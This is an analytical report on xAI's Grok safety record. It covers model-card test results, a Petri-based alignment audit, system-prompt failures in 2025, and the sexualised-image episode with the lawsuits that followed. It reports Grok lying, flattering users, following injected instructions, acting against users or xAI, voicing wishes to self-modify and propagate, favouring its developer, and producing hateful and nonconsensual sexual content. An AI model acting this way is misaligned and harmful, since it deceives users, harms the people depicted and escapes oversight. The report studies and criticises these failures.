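| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 46% | 4% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 30% | 33% |

Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, the rate of lying fell by more than a third, the rate of malicious work doubled, and successful prompt injections became about sixteen times as common. The standard version of AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, has 629 attacks. If xAI used all of them, the number that succeeded rose from about a dozen to about two hundred, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

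The settings don't fully match, and the mismatch is worst for MASK. xAI used a "modified version" of the questions for Grok 4.20 and didn't explain the changes. The Grok 4 Fast result shows that an instruction alone can lower the lying rate by 26 percentage points, more than the 16-point improvement from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20. Grok 4.20 may well be more honest than Grok 4, but their MASK scores aren't enough to establish that.

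On AgentHarm, xAI seems to have given both models the same kind of task without jailbreaks, and it reported no changes to AgentDojo, but the models' safeguards differed. Grok 4 had a system prompt containing the refusal policy and a warning about attacks. xAI said it trained Grok 4.20 to reason about the policy, but did not specify the system prompt it used in these tests. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which underlying model is more resistant, though it is better evidence of the protection customers received, provided that xAI tested both models as it deployed them. Grok 4.1 also had safety training, and attacks on it rarely succeeded, so the change in method can't be the whole explanation.

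xAI offers a possible cause. It suggests that Grok 4.20 became more honest because it follows instructions better, and that the same improvement made it more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. A model that obeys instructions more reliably might also obey the ones an attacker has hidden in an email. Better obedience would reduce lying on MASK only if somebody had told the model to be honest, though, since the scenarios themselves push it to lie. So xAI's explanation makes most sense if Grok 4.20 took the test with an instruction of that kind.

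A reader of the Grok 4.20 card could easily miss that the model did worse than Grok 4 on AgentHarm and AgentDojo, because xAI gave no earlier figures for either test. It did give Grok 4's scores for lying and flattery, most of which had improved. Below the new results, xAI wrote that safety training had greatly improved Grok's resistance to attack. It had used the same sentence for Grok 4.1, when the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Prompt injection, which AgentDojo tests, is a particular danger for Grok because it reads posts on X, which any stranger can write.

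Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, also varied between models. In xAI's test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without, then fell to 4% for Grok 4.20. xAI also tested for political bias, scoring pairs of answers from 0, for equal treatment of both sides, to 1, for a significant difference in tone. The average score worsened from 0.36 for Grok 4 to 0.79 for Grok 4 Fast, and xAI then left the test out of its next two full model cards.

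### The alignment audit

The best part of the Grok 4.20 card is an alignment audit, a search for harmful tendencies that ordinary test questions might miss. Stein-Perlman had asked for this kind of work when he criticised the August 2025 framework. xAI adapted Petri 2.0, an auditing tool from researchers at Anthropic. xAI staff wrote short starting scenarios by hand, and the tool developed each into a detailed situation that pressured Grok to misbehave. xAI then reported how often Grok misbehaved.

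| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Helps with misuse when using tools | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Helps when the system prompt encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Confirms a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Acts against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Acts against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Mentions that it may be in a test | 10% | 8% | 9% |

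When xAI released Grok 4.1, it wrote in the model card that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. Nearly five months later, its audit found that Grok 4.1 had helped with misuse in a third of the chat scenarios. Both findings could be accurate, because the earlier test used single requests with obviously bad intent, whereas the audit built up a situation around the model, which is closer to what a determined person would do. But anyone who relied on the first card would have thought the model much safer than the audit found it to be.

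The sabotage results are harder to judge. xAI tested whether Grok would act on its own initiative against the people it was working for when their aims were highly unethical. In one example, the model came across a plan to flood a village. Many people would want a human employee to act in that situation, but a developer worried about loss of control would prefer a model that refuses to help and leaves further action to people, because a model that intervenes against every apparent crime will sometimes be wrong. On that view, the fall from 23% to 14% is an improvement. It is less clear why Grok acted against users more than three times as often as against xAI. The scenarios may have differed, or Grok may have learned to favour its developer.

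In a more open-ended part of the audit, xAI asked what Grok would do if it had no duties or constraints. Grok's reply expressed a wish to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. This is weak evidence of what the model would do, because its training data includes a lot of science fiction about machines with these goals. xAI would probably have left the reply out if it had wanted only to reassure its customers.

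xAI also acknowledged that a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so the 9% is a minimum. If Grok behaves better when it suspects a test, the other figures are too low. xAI gave unnamed outside evaluators an early version of the model as well, some to test its refusals and some to look for deception and scheming, but it published none of their results.

### A longer card with less about control

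The Grok 4.6 card is about five times as long as the Grok 4.20 card, but it has no alignment audit and no results for AgentHarm or AgentDojo. Only two of its tests, on lying and sycophancy, deal directly with tendencies that might make a model hard to control. xAI said the card's main purpose was to describe what the model could do, and it gave more pages to coding, office work and engineering than to safety.

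The strangest omission is AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection. xAI sells Grok 4.6 for long tasks that the model carries out alone, and offers it inside Cursor and as an add-in for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. All of these uses involve reading files that other people wrote, so prompt injection matters more for this model than it did for Grok 4. In the last published result, a third of attacks succeeded. Customers can't tell from the new card whether xAI has fixed the problem.

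The missing audit may have an innocent explanation. xAI released Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5, and in its June framework it promised a full assessment only once a year. It may also have put an audit in the reports it owes European regulators, which aren't public. The results may also have been bad. A lack of resources is a less likely explanation, because xAI already had the auditing tool and thanked 14 outside firms in the card for help with testing. It credited only one of them, Scale AI, with a safety result.

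xAI also treats as a selling point something its rivals treat partly as a danger. It asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to make its own chat service faster. In five hours Grok worked through 297 ideas and proposed seven changes, and xAI put three of them into use. The gains were small, at most 3.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic test how well their models can do AI research partly because a model that speeds up its own development could outrun the people supervising it. SpaceXAI wrote instead that such models would reinforce a loop of further improvement, and did not discuss the risk.

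xAI changed how it scores MASK, so its latest figures can't be compared with the old ones. It no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and aware of it. Under the earlier scoring, Grok 4.20 lied 27% of the time. Under the new rule, the rate was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and nearly tripled in a month, to 1.90% for Grok 4.6. The change addresses a real weakness in the test, since an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But almost every MASK question gives the model a role, so a generous grader could excuse nearly all of its lies. xAI could show how much the new rule affects the rate by scoring one model both ways, but it has not published such a comparison.

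xAI's claim that Grok 4.6 is below the "safety thresholds" in its framework for dual-use knowledge of biology and chemistry is even harder to check, because the public framework contains no such figures. The only limits xAI has published for these tests are the examples in its February 2025 draft, and Grok 4.6 is well above them. It scored 67% on VCT, where the example limit was 15%, and 90% on WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge useful for biological weapons, where the example limit was 65%. xAI never adopted those limits, so it presumably means others. Unless it publishes them, "below the threshold" means only that xAI considers the result acceptable.

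Grok 4.6 did improve in several ways on Grok 4.5.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers after standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Answers on StrongReject, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Refuses dangerous biology requests | 97.9% | 100% |
| Refuses dangerous chemistry requests | 96.7% | 100% |
| Complies with harmful or dual-use hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Fails to respond safely to self-harm prompts | 0.50% | 0.84% |

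The gains are mostly on weapons, where a failure could do the most damage. xAI also began testing jailbreaks that develop over a long conversation, and 1% of these succeeded. However, xAI wrote or assembled most of the tests itself, and outsiders wrote StrongReject, the jailbreak test on which Grok got worse. The 0.73% for Grok 4.5 also looks less reassuring given *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, in which outside testers found Grok 4.5 the easiest of four models to break.

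### What changed after publication

A model card describes one version of a model at one time, and both can change. On 20 July 2026, six days after the first Grok 4.5 card, xAI issued a revision under the same title, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). xAI had first written that Grok took the tests of weapons knowledge with its safeguards on, but in the revision it wrote that they were off. The scores were the same, 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry. The first description was presumably a mistake, but an important one. A score of 90.9% with the safeguards off measures what Grok knows, while the same score with them on would mean that they had hardly stopped it from answering.

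xAI also corrected its comparison of models on a test of hacking ability. It had originally compared Grok 4.5 with two rivals and put it first, with 80.4%, but had given Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of zero because that model had refused the tasks. In the revision, xAI used a result from Anthropic's own card, 78.1%, and added stronger models, which put Grok third of six. The new comparison is much fairer. But xAI also mistakenly replaced Grok's score on a search test, 85.3%, with its score on an unrelated test of database predictions, 38.4%. Nobody seems to have checked the document very carefully, which makes it harder to trust the safety results that outsiders cannot reproduce.

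Grok 4.6 changed after its release. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested whether the model would refuse dangerous work disguised as ordinary research and still help with legitimate experiments. *Analyzing Grok 4.6 safeguards* reports that the version in use at the time did better than any other model the company had tested, and much better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6. On 1 September, SpaceXAI announced that Grok was the only model to score above 50% on both parts of the test.

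xAI had evidently strengthened the safeguards within weeks, which is what a careful developer should do after a poor result. It also means that the August card no longer describes the model people were using. When xAI released Grok 4.7 three weeks later, it advertised record results for blocking malicious requests on two tests, according to Deutscher. One was LatchBio's, and the other was HackerBench, which xAI wrote itself.

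## Grok's text failures in 2025 and their causes

Grok's text replies got xAI into trouble five times in 2025. By xAI's own account, at least three of these failures began with a change to Grok's instructions, not a new model. The precautions that might have prevented the failures are cheap, so a lack of money can hardly explain what happened.

### How one line reaches every user

When someone tags Grok in a post on X, xAI's software combines the system prompt, the thread, any results from Grok's searches and the user's question into one text, and the model generates a reply from it. The model starts afresh each time, so a change to the system prompt takes effect for all users from the next reply.

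The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Times journalists tested the effect of Grok's system prompt by asking it 41 political questions under prompts xAI had written at different dates. By 11 July 2025, xAI's edits had moved more than half of the answers to the right. FlowingData (2025) quotes the Times as saying that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers, so the edits did change what Grok said, though not always in the direction Musk wanted.

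Changes to Grok could also be very quick. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WBUR, 2025).

Software companies have ordinary ways of making such edits safely. A second person reads the change, and automatic tests check it on a fixed set of questions. The company then releases it to a small share of users and watches the results before releasing it to everyone else (a staged release). It also keeps the old version ready to restore at once (a rollback).

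If a bad edit spoils 2% of replies, a test of 200 replies has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of including at least one bad one, as long as the test questions resemble what users ask. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives xAI's prices for Grok 4 as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a test of 5,000 replies, with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each, would cost a customer $105, and xAI would presumably pay less.

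### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find the line because xAI let people read the prompt. According to *MechaHitler*, a video by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, xAI had used the system prompt two days earlier to stop Grok from saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty.

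Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Fortune (2025) reports. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said it was "obviously not in line with our values", according to The Decoder (2025).

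If Babuschkin's account is right, xAI's procedures were more at fault than the employee, because one person could change Grok's answers about the company's owner for every user without anyone else's approval. Deleting the line did not prevent anyone from adding another.

### May: South Africa

Somebody changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. For a few hours, Grok repeatedly raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics and received them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

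Musk, who was born in South Africa, had made similar accusations against its leaders. Grok told one user that xAI had instructed it to address the subject. A chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence, but xAI then confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, without naming the person responsible. xAI also wrote that the change had "circumvented" its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). So xAI had a review process by May, but an employee could get around it.

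This time xAI promised more than a deletion. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and let the public comment on every change, IT-Online reports. It would prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a "24/7 monitoring team", according to SpaceDaily.

That week Grok also told a user it was sceptical that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the May edit caused this, though members of Congress later wrote that xAI had blamed the edit. If the edit was the cause, an instruction about South African politics affected an answer about European history, and a company would need to test its edits on unrelated subjects too.

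If xAI kept its May promises, they would probably have prevented another edit of the same kind, but the next failure came from a different part of the system.

### July: sixteen hours

Over the 4 July weekend, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI had also instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described the complaints about this instruction on the morning of Tuesday 8 July.

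By then Grok was praising Hitler, repeating antisemitic stereotypes and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It also wrote violent sexual fantasies about a political commentator. Within one hour it repeated a trope popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of both houses of Congress sent to Musk two weeks later.

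xAI published a technical explanation on 12 July, and a web page called *groks instructies* reproduces it in full. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated some code that prepares the text for the model. The update accidentally added a set of retired instructions. By taking instructions out and trying again, xAI's staff traced the bad behaviour to three of them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

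The rule about tone could do so much damage because it made Grok's tone depend on whoever was already talking. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges on X, found that people made about 80% of their requests inside existing threads. In an abusive thread, Grok would write more abuse, which it then read as part of the thread before its next reply. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's conversations on X, contains a milder case in which a user swore at Grok and it swore back while correctly explaining why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water.

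xAI's explanation fits one important fact: the trouble was confined to the public bot. xAI said so, and Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, also knew of no reports that the private version of Grok had misbehaved. But the explanation may be incomplete. Mowshowitz describes a slide that began over the holiday weekend and included stereotyped answers about Jewish film executives, apparently before the update of 7 July. He doubted that the new line about political incorrectness could have caused all this, and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. xAI maintained that the cause was independent of the underlying model. On the same day, however, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative (2025) reports. They could both be partly right, since an instruction can only bring out what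 a model has learned in training.

xAI's slow response is more damaging to it than the cause of the failure. Its staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., so Grok kept posting for more than three hours after xAI knew. The company spent that time looking for the cause, but it could have restored everything to its state the previous evening before finding it.

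After finding the cause, xAI deleted the retired instructions, replayed the threads that had set Grok off, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. Replaying the threads was a sensible test, though it mainly guards against the same failure recurring. xAI also said that it already tested changes end to end, including how the bot responded to different kinds of people on X. Either the 7 July update did not go through those tests or it passed them, and xAI did not say which.

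### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 the following evening. Users soon found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, tried this himself. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Grok did the same for questions about abortion and immigration, but not when somebody asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder.

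Willison found nothing about Musk in the instructions he could see. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides. He guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) makes this explanation more plausible. When the researchers told a model that another company had made it, the model began to prefer that company.

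The new model, Grok 4, had a similar problem when people asked its surname. It doesn't have one, so it searched the internet, found jokes about the public bot's posts from the previous week, and answered "Hitler".

xAI fixed both problems in the system prompt six days after the release. It told Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis", and that it could not trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later strengthened the second instruction with the words "even when asked", as Willison (2025) noted.

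None of the May promises would have prevented this. There was no unauthorised change, and a reviewer could have read the whole system prompt without finding anything about Musk. To find the problem, someone would have had to ask Grok 4 about politics with its search tools switched on. That isn't difficult, and Willison saw it on his first attempt.

Grok still tends to treat xAI leniently. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about AI companies. On a scale where 1 would mean total partiality towards a model's own developer, xAI's models scored 0.15. Grok 4.3 dismissed the Musk searches as "a transient reasoning quirk" and praised xAI for fixing it quickly, although Finke and Casper chose that reply because it was extreme. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek also favoured their makers, so this milder bias is not unique to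 xAI.

### November: praise for Musk

For much of Thursday 20 November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter, cleverer and more attractive than some of history's most accomplished people. Users had begun to notice these claims earlier that week. Moore, reporting for the British radio station LBC, says that Grok stopped answering requests for such comparisons on Friday.

Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning requests that trick a model into saying something it shouldn't. He had a point. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) reports that users were baiting Grok with increasingly absurd contests. But many of the questions were open-ended, according to The Daily Beast (2025). Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* describes one that simply asked whether Musk or the basketball player LeBron James was more fit, which Grok got wrong without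 being tricked.

The real cause is unclear. xAI had released Grok 4.1 three days before that Thursday, and in xAI's own tests the new model agreed with users' mistakes more often than Grok 4 had. That is a different fault from flattering Musk, so the connection is only a guess. Grok's refusal to make comparisons stopped the embarrassment but didn't show that xAI had found the cause of the bias.

### Which precautions would have worked

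The table is a rough judgement of which ordinary controls would have caught each failure before it reached most users.

| Failure | A second reader | Automatic tests | Release to a few users first |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: ignored sources | Yes | Yes, with questions about Musk | Possibly |
| May: South Africa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 July: "MechaHitler" | Only by spotting the retired instructions | Yes, with hostile threads | Yes |
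| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | No | Yes, with search switched on | Yes |
| November: praise for Musk | Unclear | Yes, by swapping in other names | Possibly |

Testing would have helped most, but xAI's promises in May focused on review. A staged release would have helped only if xAI's staff had read the replies themselves. *Asking Grok* found that the typical reply gets 44 views and no likes, so a company that waits for complaints will miss most bad answers until one spreads.

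An automatic alarm was also possible. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that detects a changed system prompt from a chatbot's answers alone. It works like this:

1. The tester asks the chatbot the same few questions several times, on two occasions.
2. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the lists for each occasion.
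3. The program shuffles the answers between the two occasions many times. If random shuffling rarely produces averages as far apart as the real ones, something has changed.

With Grok 4 and a system prompt based on its real one, the test correctly classified all 50 pairs, 37 with a change and 13 without. It does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so it would have added little in May, when the main problem was that an employee had avoided review. In July, xAI's staff did not know that Grok's instructions had changed at all, and an hourly check might have alerted them before midnight. At Kröger and Barkett's threshold of 5%, hourly checks would raise about one false alarm a day, so xAI would need a stricter threshold or staff to check the alarms.

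### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI has largely kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that xAI regularly released them for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X, among others. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. On this point xAI was more open than several much richer companies.

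Still, the prompts xAI published have not always matched the ones Grok was using. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct had never appeared in the published versions. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and he suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website also exposed the instructions for several characters, including one meant to convince users of conspiracy theories. These characters are not on the institute's list of published prompts.

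Publication also can't show what xAI changes through training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about abortion, and which users it would answer, changed between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended these changes.

It is harder to tell whether xAI kept its promise of review. The company had said that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review, but in July the retired instructions reached Grok through other code. xAI may therefore have kept the literal terms of its promise while Grok still received instructions that nobody had checked. The members of Congress asked Musk what checks xAI had introduced since May and whether the July update had gone through the usual process. xAI's statement of 12 July did not mention the May promise.

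xAI's round-the-clock monitoring failed its first serious test in July. The bad update went live at 11 p.m. in California, when it was morning in Europe. Polish users noticed the change in Grok that morning, according to 80,000 Hours, but xAI's staff did not notice until morning in California. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes about five employees. xAI could afford that, so either it had not set up the team by then or the team was watching the wrong things.

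### Does offensive text matter for safety?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe consider these episodes irrelevant to that risk. In online discussions of Grok 4, they argued that a model's danger depends on what it can do and has almost nothing to do with how polite its text is. A polite model that could design a pathogen, for example, would be far more dangerous than a rude one that couldn't. Almost any model will write hateful text before its developer trains it not to. On this view, that training protects the company's brand, and a company that neglects it gives up only the appearance of safety.

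This seems right about the content of the posts. Antisemitic posts harm the people they target, but they are not evidence that Grok could help somebody build a weapon or that it could escape human control. Even Mowshowitz, who thought the July failure was extremely serious, judged that it had done little lasting harm.

The way the failures happened is a better reason to worry. 80,000 Hours argues that the July failure showed "insufficient control, insufficient caution", and that more powerful systems might be just as vulnerable to a mistaken update. According to xAI, Grok 4 refused to help with serious crimes, including making weapons, in large part because of text in its system prompt. An update that removed or overrode that text would reach every user as fast as the July update did. It might also take much longer to discover, because someone who received useful advice about a pathogen would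 be unlikely to post a screenshot, and they would still have the advice after xAI reversed the update.

This argument has limits. By August, xAI also had separate filters for dangerous biology and chemistry, which a bad system prompt would not necessarily disable. And if a model had acquired harmful aims in training, reviewing every edit to its instructions would not remove them. But the people responsible for such a model would need to know what it was running on and be able to stop it quickly, and in July xAI's staff could do neither with a chatbot on the company's own website.

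Even a rich company can have one accident like this, but xAI had already been warned. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter. Users got it to deny the Holocaust, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. xAI knew about Tay, and by July 2025 it had also had two warnings of its own in five months. The tests it needed would have taken perhaps an hour and cost very little.

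## The sexualised-image episode and how governments and customers responded

Grok's text failures in 2025 were mostly accidents, and xAI reversed them within hours or days. The worst episode began at the end of the year with a feature that worked as xAI had built it. Users of X asked Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, into sexualised pictures, and for about two weeks it did so in public with few restrictions.

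If fear of courts and regulators makes developers careful, it should have made xAI careful in this case. Victims could see what had happened to them, X had a dated record of who had requested what, and sexualised images of children are illegal almost everywhere.

### From photograph to public post

xAI gave all X users Grok's image generation and editing tools in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes. Anyone could then reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and type an instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, but its users had to look for it and then find somewhere to share the results. X supplied the photographs, the software and the audience together. Deleting a picture gave its victim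 limited relief, because other people could already have copied it.

A developer can block sexualised images by refusing requests because of their wording, refusing to edit certain photographs, or having a second model inspect the finished picture before posting it. Virginia argues that most major developers designed their products to prevent such images but Musk's companies declined to. It cites xAI's published system prompt, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" as proof that somebody was under age. xAI had begun publishing its prompts voluntarily after the South Africa incident in May 2025. Now that one has become evidence against the company, other developers may conclude that it is safer not to publish theirs.

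### Earlier warnings

*The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that Grok's first image generator, released in August 2024, soon produced explicit pictures of people without their consent. Six months later, Musk asked people on X for their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post". By May 2025, reporters had found that Grok would undress women in photographs when users replied with a simple request. xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring of the bot that same month. *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, also by Branch, recounts that more than thirty public interest groups warned the White House about Grok's safeguards months before the December flood.

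J.B. Branch works for Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants federal agencies to stop using Grok. His figure that X removed only 14,571 posts in the first half of 2024 is weak evidence, because Grok had no image generator then. The reports from May 2025 are much stronger evidence, because they described the same behaviour that became a scandal seven months later.

X also had a legal duty to look for such problems, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X has produced three of these assessments, none of which considered Grok. In one, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and xAI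 and concluded that Grok was either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed, though X could argue that it was a separate service. X and Grok had also had the same owner since March 2025.

### How many pictures

The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. These percentages do not show how many such images there were.

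The New York Times estimated that Grok posted about 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Grok had posted only about 300,000 images of any kind in the previous nine days. The increase began on the day Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X sued in 2023. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Software identified the sexualised images, and people checked those that might show children. From this sample, CCDH estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

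A sample of that size gives the larger figure a margin of error of only about 1%. The smaller figure is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so its margin of error is about 20%, which gives a range of 18,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definitions matter more than its sampling. It counted images of people in swimwear or similarly revealing clothes and didn't examine the requests, so its total includes people who had agreed and people who never existed. The sample doesn't support Branch's claim of 3 million "nonconsensual" images or Vergnolle's of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But the scale is enormous on any reasonable reading. Even if only one in ten of the images in the Times's estimate showed a real person who hadn't agreed, Grok was posting 20,000 of those a day.

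### What xAI restricted

X first responded by warning users. At the start of January it said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as for other illegal posts, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk said that he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok. He added that Grok made pictures only when users asked, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts could sometimes produce unexpected results. Users were responsible for what they requested, but a company shares that responsibility when it grants requests it could have refused, and many of these requests required no such hacking.

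Around 9 January, Grok stopped generating and editing images on X for users who did not pay. The restriction may have deterred some people, because paying users are easier to identify, but Virginia's lawyers wrote that it "simply made that generation profitable".

The first serious restriction came in mid-January, when X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, called this "a welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation. According to Branch, several tests found that Grok's separate app and website would still make such pictures. Virginia now alleges that X's January statements about the fix were false or misleading.

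Reuters journalists also tested Grok after the restrictions. They asked for sexualised pictures of people and told Grok that those people had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round some days later, though with so few requests the fall could be chance. Rival chatbots refused the same requests. Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok in October 2026, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), so xAI was still fixing the feature ten months after its release.

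SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, says that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports them to the police. "Promptly" is fair if measured from the worldwide complaints of early January, but the first serious restriction came eight months after May 2025.

### Investigations and lawsuits

The table gives the main official actions over Grok's images and their state at the beginning of December 2026.

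| Jurisdiction | Action | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| California | Investigation and cease-and-desist letter, January | No penalty reported |
| Arizona | Investigation, January | No outcome reported |
| Baltimore | Lawsuit, 24 March | No judgment reported |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, 23 November | At an early stage |
| New Mexico | Lawsuit, 1 December | At an early stage |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom investigation, 12 January | Open, in its decision phase |
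| European Union | Digital Services Act investigation, January | Undecided |
| France | Criminal investigation; police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February | No outcome reported |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Temporary blocks on Grok, January | Lifted within about three weeks |

In the United States, nearly all of the government response has come from states and cities. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), dated 16 January, reports that Rob Bonta demanded that the company immediately stop creating and distributing these images. Arizona is investigating similar issues, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*. More than 30 attorneys general then wrote to xAI together. They asked how the company would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible,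 and let X users decide beforehand whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*.

Baltimore was the largest city to sue xAI over the images (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*). The city sued under its consumer protection law, as the three states did later under theirs. Such laws punish companies for deceiving the public, so part of the case against xAI is that it called Grok safe. Deception is easier to prove than negligence if the company's statements were plainly untrue, but companies may respond to such suits by promising less.

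New Mexico's lawsuit is the broadest. According to *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026), the 83-page complaint names Musk himself, X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, and makes six claims. One concerns children's data and another the unauthorised practice of law and medicine. The state says that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, including real children, and that xAI's management ignored warnings from employees, testers and users. Attorney General Raúl Torrez said companies could not release such a product and then "claim they have no responsibility for what that product does". *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the state did not say in its announcement when the warnings came. A warning before December 2025 would show that xAI knew of the danger when it gave everyone the tool.

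New Mexico's decision to sue SpaceX and Musk could affect incentives even before a verdict. By suing SpaceX, the state is trying to reach the parent company's money, which the corporate structure of February 2026 had kept separate from xAI's liabilities. It is also trying to make Musk pay for the decisions of the company he controls. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

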